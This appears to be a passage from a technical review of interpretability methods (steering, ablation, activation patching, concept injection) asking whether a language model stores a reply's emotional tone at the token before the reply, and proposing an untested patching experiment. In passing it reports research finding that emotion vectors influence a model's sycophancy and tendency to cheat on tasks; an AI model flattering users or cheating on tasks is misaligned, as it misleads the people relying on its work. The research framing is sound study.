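Blocking attention partway through a reply would be more informative. A researcher could supply an emotionally flat reply, such as the router instructions, and block all attention to the user's message and the turn boundary for ten tokens. If the model retrieves the tone from those positions, a probe that could read the tone before the block should fail during it and work again afterwards. If the probe can still read the tone during the block, the vectors at earlier tokens of the reply must also carry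 it.

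## Does changing these internal states change the reply?

Changing the emotional content of a model's vectors can change what the model writes. But most experiments change the vectors at many tokens at once, so they don't show which position matters. The best evidence about a single position comes from Gemma-3-27B, where swapping the vectors at the end-of-turn token often reversed the model's choice between two tasks. That result concerns preference, and the emotion studies include no equivalent result for the tone of a reply.

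### Why an accurate probe is not enough

A model may make little use of information that a probe can read. Gilg and colleagues fitted preference probes to Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B. At the layers where they tried to change the models' choices, the probe was slightly more accurate in Qwen (0.946) than in Gemma (0.874). Yet pushing the models' internal vectors along the probe's direction moved Gemma's choices by 0.94, where 1 is complete control, and Qwen's by only 0.06.

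The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and earlier work found that pushing along one direction has less effect in models of this kind. Pushing up to 40 times harder still moved Qwen's choices by no more than 0.17.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its vectors and see what happens to the output:

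| Method | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a direction to the vectors | Later steps respond to that direction |
| Ablation | Removes a direction from the vectors | The model was relying on that direction |
| Activation patching | Replaces a vector with one from another prompt | The vector carries information that affects the output |

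Any of these methods can test a single position, but only if the researcher leaves all the others alone.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple $c$ of a direction $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$ to the vector at a token:

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + c\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma two tasks and let it choose which one to do. At layer 23, they added the preference direction at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. When the change was 6 percent of the vectors' average length, Gemma chose the task where they had added the direction about 99 percent of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that same task about 1 percent of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Changing the vectors at only one task's tokens had about half the effect of changing them at both.

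They chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, but that can hardly explain such a large effect. A more important limit is that steering can work at a position where the model doesn't normally store its preference. The paper is also inconsistent about which tokens were steered. An appendix gives the end-of-turn token, but the main text describes steering each task's own tokens, and only that method allows the two tasks to be pushed in opposite directions.

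The same direction also changed the tone of open-ended replies, but the effect depended on the character Gemma was playing. When the prompt described an evil character, steering raised a judge model's rating of how evil the replies sounded from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant's replies stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every steering strength. Steering towards sadness could also have different effects after different prompts.

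Steering with emotion directions also changes replies. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) tested three models on 80 scenarios per emotion and found that stronger steering produced text that a judge model rated as more emotional. According to Khan and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect its preferences, its sycophancy and its tendency to cheat on tasks.

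Results like these rarely show what happens at a particular position in the prompt. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Right Token, Right Time* that most methods push every token the model generates. Each word of the reply then gets its own push, so no emotional information has to travel from the prompt. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the direction, the strength and the share of reply tokens pushed the same, and varied only which tokens they pushed. Pushing tokens that had strayed from the target behaviour changed the output more than pushing the same number of tokens chosen in other ways. The choice of token therefore matters, at least within the reply.

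### Steering at the end of the prompt

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* comes closest to steering the position just before the reply. The researchers added an emotion direction at the last token of the user's input, in layers 11 to 20 of Llama 3.2 3B, without instructing the model to express an emotion. The reply expressed the target emotion 91.22 percent of the time, compared with 98.96 percent when they instructed the model to express it.

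At each layer, the push was 8 times the root mean square of the vector's entries. A vector with 3,072 entries is √3072, or about 55, times as long as that root mean square, so each push was about 14 percent of the vector's length. The model received ten of these pushes in a row, while Gemma received a single push of 6 percent. Pushes this strong can put a model into a state that no ordinary message would produce. The result shows that an emotion added at that token can set the tone of a reply, but it doesn't show that the token normally holds an emotion.

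The test is also ambiguous in the same way as the study's circuit experiment. If the researchers changed the internal state at each new token as it became the last one, they were steering the whole reply.

### Why random directions matter

Any large enough change to a model's vectors will affect its output, so researchers compare a meaningful direction with random ones. Khan and colleagues did this with 50 random directions in their two small Qwen models. They pushed every token of a tweet by 5 percent of its vector's length and measured how far the model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative" moved, in units of log probability:

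| Direction | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, before cleaning | 0.112 | 0.276 |
| Valence, after cleaning | 0.393 | 1.214 |
| Median of the random directions | 0.057 | 0.136 |
| Largest of the random directions | 0.187 | 0.590 |

The uncleaned valence direction had about twice the effect of a typical random direction, but at least one random direction had a larger effect. If the researchers had compared it with only one or two random directions, they could easily have concluded that the valence direction was special. The cleaned direction had about twice the effect of the strongest random one, which is much better evidence that it is special.

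### Removing a direction

Ablation asks whether a model relies on a direction. Khan and colleagues removed all eight emotion directions together, again at every token of the text. If the columns of $\mathbf{Q}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, then

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t - \beta\,\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{h}_t$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction removed. With $\beta = 1$, accuracy at labelling tweets fell by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one. Removing the same number of random dimensions cost only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

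That comparison is unfair because the two removals differ in size. In the smaller model, seven random dimensions out of 896 hold about 0.8 percent of a vector's squared length, while the emotion dimensions held 4.66 percent. In the larger model, the figures were 0.35 and 8.10 percent. Removing more of a vector would probably do more damage whatever that part represented.

So Khan and colleagues measured how much each random removal changed a text's vectors, then lowered $\beta$ for that text until the emotion removal changed them by the same amount. The extra losses mentioned earlier, 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger one, were measured after this matching.

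These figures are easy to misread, because the matched test leaves most of the emotional component in place. The squared size of the change grows with $\beta^2$, so a typical value for the smaller model is

$$\beta \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.77}{4.66}} \approx 0.41$$

and for the larger model it is about 0.21. The extra losses therefore come from removing roughly 40 and 20 percent of the component. They show that the model is more sensitive to these directions than to random ones, but they don't measure how much it depends on them in total.

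The effect was also limited to tweets. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points. Khan and colleagues made eight comparisons, covering two models, two datasets, and directions with and without cleaning. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one of the eight would pass the usual 5 percent threshold about a third of the time. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, all four tweet results were still significant, two of them barely, but none of the film-review results were. Only the smaller model's two tweet results passed a stricter check.

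The researchers call the results exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the 600 tweets, and they do not claim to have found a specifically emotional mechanism. The emotion dimensions contain 57 to 67 percent of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, while random dimensions contain about 1 percent. Removing the emotion dimensions therefore also removes much of the positive or negative sentiment that the task depends on. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of something else that varies a lot between tweets, such as formality.

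### A direction can control a choice without being needed for it

Gilg and colleagues also ablated the preference direction in Gemma, removing it from every token, and 98 to 99 percent of the model's choices stayed the same. This was true even at layer 23, where steering had almost complete control over the choices. Removing a random direction changed more of them, leaving only 75 to 96 percent the same.

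They suggest that the model can do without this direction because many others also contribute to the choice, while removing a random direction may slightly disrupt several of them. They add that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to affect the choice. Removing random directions may also have done more damage because the researchers matched the number of directions but not the size of the change. If Gemma's vectors extend only a short way along the preference direction, removing it changes them less than removing a random one does. The matching that Khan and colleagues used could test this.

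An ablation that leaves the reply's emotional tone unchanged is weak evidence that the tone doesn't depend on the targeted information. If a researcher removed a sadness direction at the pre-reply token and the replies stayed just as gentle, the model might still have the same information in other directions or at other tokens.

### Swapping the vectors at one token

Activation patching uses vectors that the model computed itself, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength or guess a direction. It also suits questions about position, because the researcher can replace the vector at one token and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

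Gilg and colleagues changed the vectors at Gemma's end-of-turn token. Suppose a prompt offers a poem first and an equation second, and Gemma chooses the poem. They ran a second prompt with the tasks in reverse order and copied the vectors at its end-of-turn token into the first prompt. When they replaced the vectors at all layers together, Gemma's choice flipped in 56.9 percent of 9,611 cases.

They then patched one layer at a time. The flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, rose over the next three layers, stayed above half from layer 28 to 34, and dropped to near zero at layer 35. Steering on the task tokens had worked at earlier layers, from 17 to 26. This order suggests the choice starts at the task tokens, reaches the end-of-turn token in the middle layers, and has passed to later tokens by layer 35. After that layer, a probe can still read the preference at the end-of-turn token, but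 changing it there no longer affects the choice.

What exactly passes through the token is less clear. In a follow-up with 200 prompts, the researchers changed the receiving prompt as well:

| Receiving prompt | Choices that flipped |
|---|---|
| Same two tasks in the other order | about 84% |
| Same, with the labels "Task A" and "Task B" changed to "Task 1" and "Task 2" | about 75% |
| Two unrelated tasks | about 31% |

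Gilg and colleagues conclude that the token stores both the chosen task's position in the list and which task it is. They say that these two cues agree when the tasks are the same, but the cues should conflict in the design they describe. If Gemma chose the poem in the reversed prompt, it chose the second task. When the token's state is pasted into the first prompt, where the equation is second, the position cue indicates the equation and the task cue still indicates the poem. If Gemma then switches to the equation, the position cue must have overridden the task cue.

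The drop to 31 percent therefore needs another explanation. Selection may explain it, since the 200 prompts flipped far more often than the full set. If the researchers picked them partly for that reason, unrelated tasks would do worse anyway. The safest conclusion is that the end-of-turn token carries an answer the model is about to give, such as "the second one".

This evidence is about preference, not emotional tone, and it doesn't cover the pre-reply token. The researchers also replaced the line break after the end-of-turn token, which had no effect by itself, but they didn't replace the role name or the last line break before the reply. Their probes predicted preferences about equally well at all three positions they compared, so we can't infer from probe accuracy whether swaps at the later two would work.

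### Patching emotions

Tak and colleagues made a similar swap for emotion, at the last token of prompts that asked the model to name an emotion. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the residual stream with the one from another text had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 of 16 the model usually named the other text's emotion. They replaced vectors in five layers at a time, because swapping fewer layers had less effect in larger models.

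Some of that success is unavoidable, because replacing the vector near the end of the model replaces the answer itself. Success from the middle layers onward is more informative, but it still concerns a one-word label. A model could output "sadness" as a label without then writing a sad or gentle reply.

Keeman also swapped vectors at the token before an emotion label. Swaps between texts that used emotion words succeeded in 75 to 87.5 percent of attempts, and swaps between scenes without emotion words succeeded in 44.6 to 62.5 percent. All 17 attempts to move a vector from a text with emotion words into a scene with a different emotion succeeded. Keeman concludes that the vector carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, which helps the model identify the scene's own emotion.

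That conclusion depends on what counts as success. Keeman defines it as a shift towards the emotion of the text that the vector came from. By that definition, if a vector from a rage text succeeds in a grief scene, it has made the model answer "rage", so it carried the specific emotion. The conclusion follows only if success meant correctly naming the scene's own emotion. The reported result doesn't settle whether the conclusion holds.

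Swapping internal states at more positions doesn't necessarily give a clearer answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) patched speech models, which process how people say something as well as their words. Swapping only the answer position in a late layer moved the output consistently in both directions. Swapping every position could also move the output, but sometimes the opposite way. Swapping the answer position in layer 1 had almost no effect. That is a weak control if the token there is the same in every prompt, because by layer 1 its vector has had little chance to pick up anything from the recording.

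### Concepts injected while the model reads

Changing a model's internal states while it reads can affect its later answers, even after the intervention stops. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, showed this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with nine concepts, including love, fear and death. They gave the model a fixed first exchange and added a concept's direction in layers 21 to 42 while the model computed the keys and values. Then they stopped adding it and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The wording was the same with and without the injection, so the model could detect it only from the stored keys and values.

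With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

The yes-or-no answers are not conclusive, because the injection also changed the probability of "yes" for some unrelated questions. For confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it moved by up to 25.8 percentage points. Asking the model to pick the concept from a list gives better evidence. With the best of 24 prompts, its internal predictions carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept, roughly enough to narrow nine options to three. Death was identifiable 89 percent of the time, while cats and bread never were. These figures come from layer 62 of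 64, and the signal was weaker in the model's output.

Earlier experiments could not separate the effect of what a model had stored from an injection from the effect of an injection still in progress. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 seemed best at noticing injected abstract concepts, especially those with some emotional charge, but the injection continued throughout the reply and so influenced every word of it.

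*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that a lasting trace does not show that the model can recognise it as a change to its own state. For emotional context, the trace matters more than the recognition, because a stored fear signal could make a later reply more cautious whether or not the model could report it. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed every token of the first exchange and asked about the concept directly, so their result does not show which token held the trace or whether it would affect tone without such a question.

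### The test that is still missing

A direct test of the pre-reply token would swap only its vectors between two prompts that call for different tones, then score the replies. The generator message needs only one changed word:

- "…the generator is running in the basement and we're all cosy now!"
- "…the generator is running in the garden and we're all cosy now!"

The writer is equally cheerful in both messages, but the basement version calls for an alarmed reply and the garden version for a friendly one. The researcher would save the vectors at the pre-reply token of the basement version, paste them into the garden version, and see whether the reply becomes alarmed.

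If the researcher replaces the vectors at every layer, the probabilities for the first word will match the basement version exactly, so the first word is not a fair test. As in the planning tests, the researcher could start both replies with the same neutral opening, such as "Thanks for telling me about this," and ask people to rate only what follows, without telling them which version they are reading.

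Two controls would help with interpretation. A swap from a different message that also calls for a friendly reply would show how much any swap disrupts the tone, and a random change of the same size would do the same for damage in general. The researcher should also repeat the swap at other positions:

| What changes the tone after the neutral opening | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping the pre-reply token alone | Later tokens use information stored there |
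| Swapping the whole turn boundary, but no single token in it | Several boundary tokens hold the information |
| Swapping "basement" for "garden" in the stored vectors, but nothing at the boundary | The reply draws on the user's words or the final punctuation |

Even if the swap clearly changed the reply, the vector might have carried the danger instead of the tone. If the model warned about a basement that the garden message never mentioned, the swap would have carried facts from the other prompt. To test for this, a second pair of prompts could keep the danger the same and change only the tone, for example by asking for a joke in one and a serious answer in the other.

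None of the emotion studies has made this swap and scored the replies. The closest results come from studies of other subjects, and they conflict. In Hanna and Ameisen's story-writing experiments, swapping the internal state at the last prompt token rarely brought the other prompt's animal into the story. But in Loos and Eberle's models, swapping the state at the last template token had a large effect on learned dispositions such as sycophancy.
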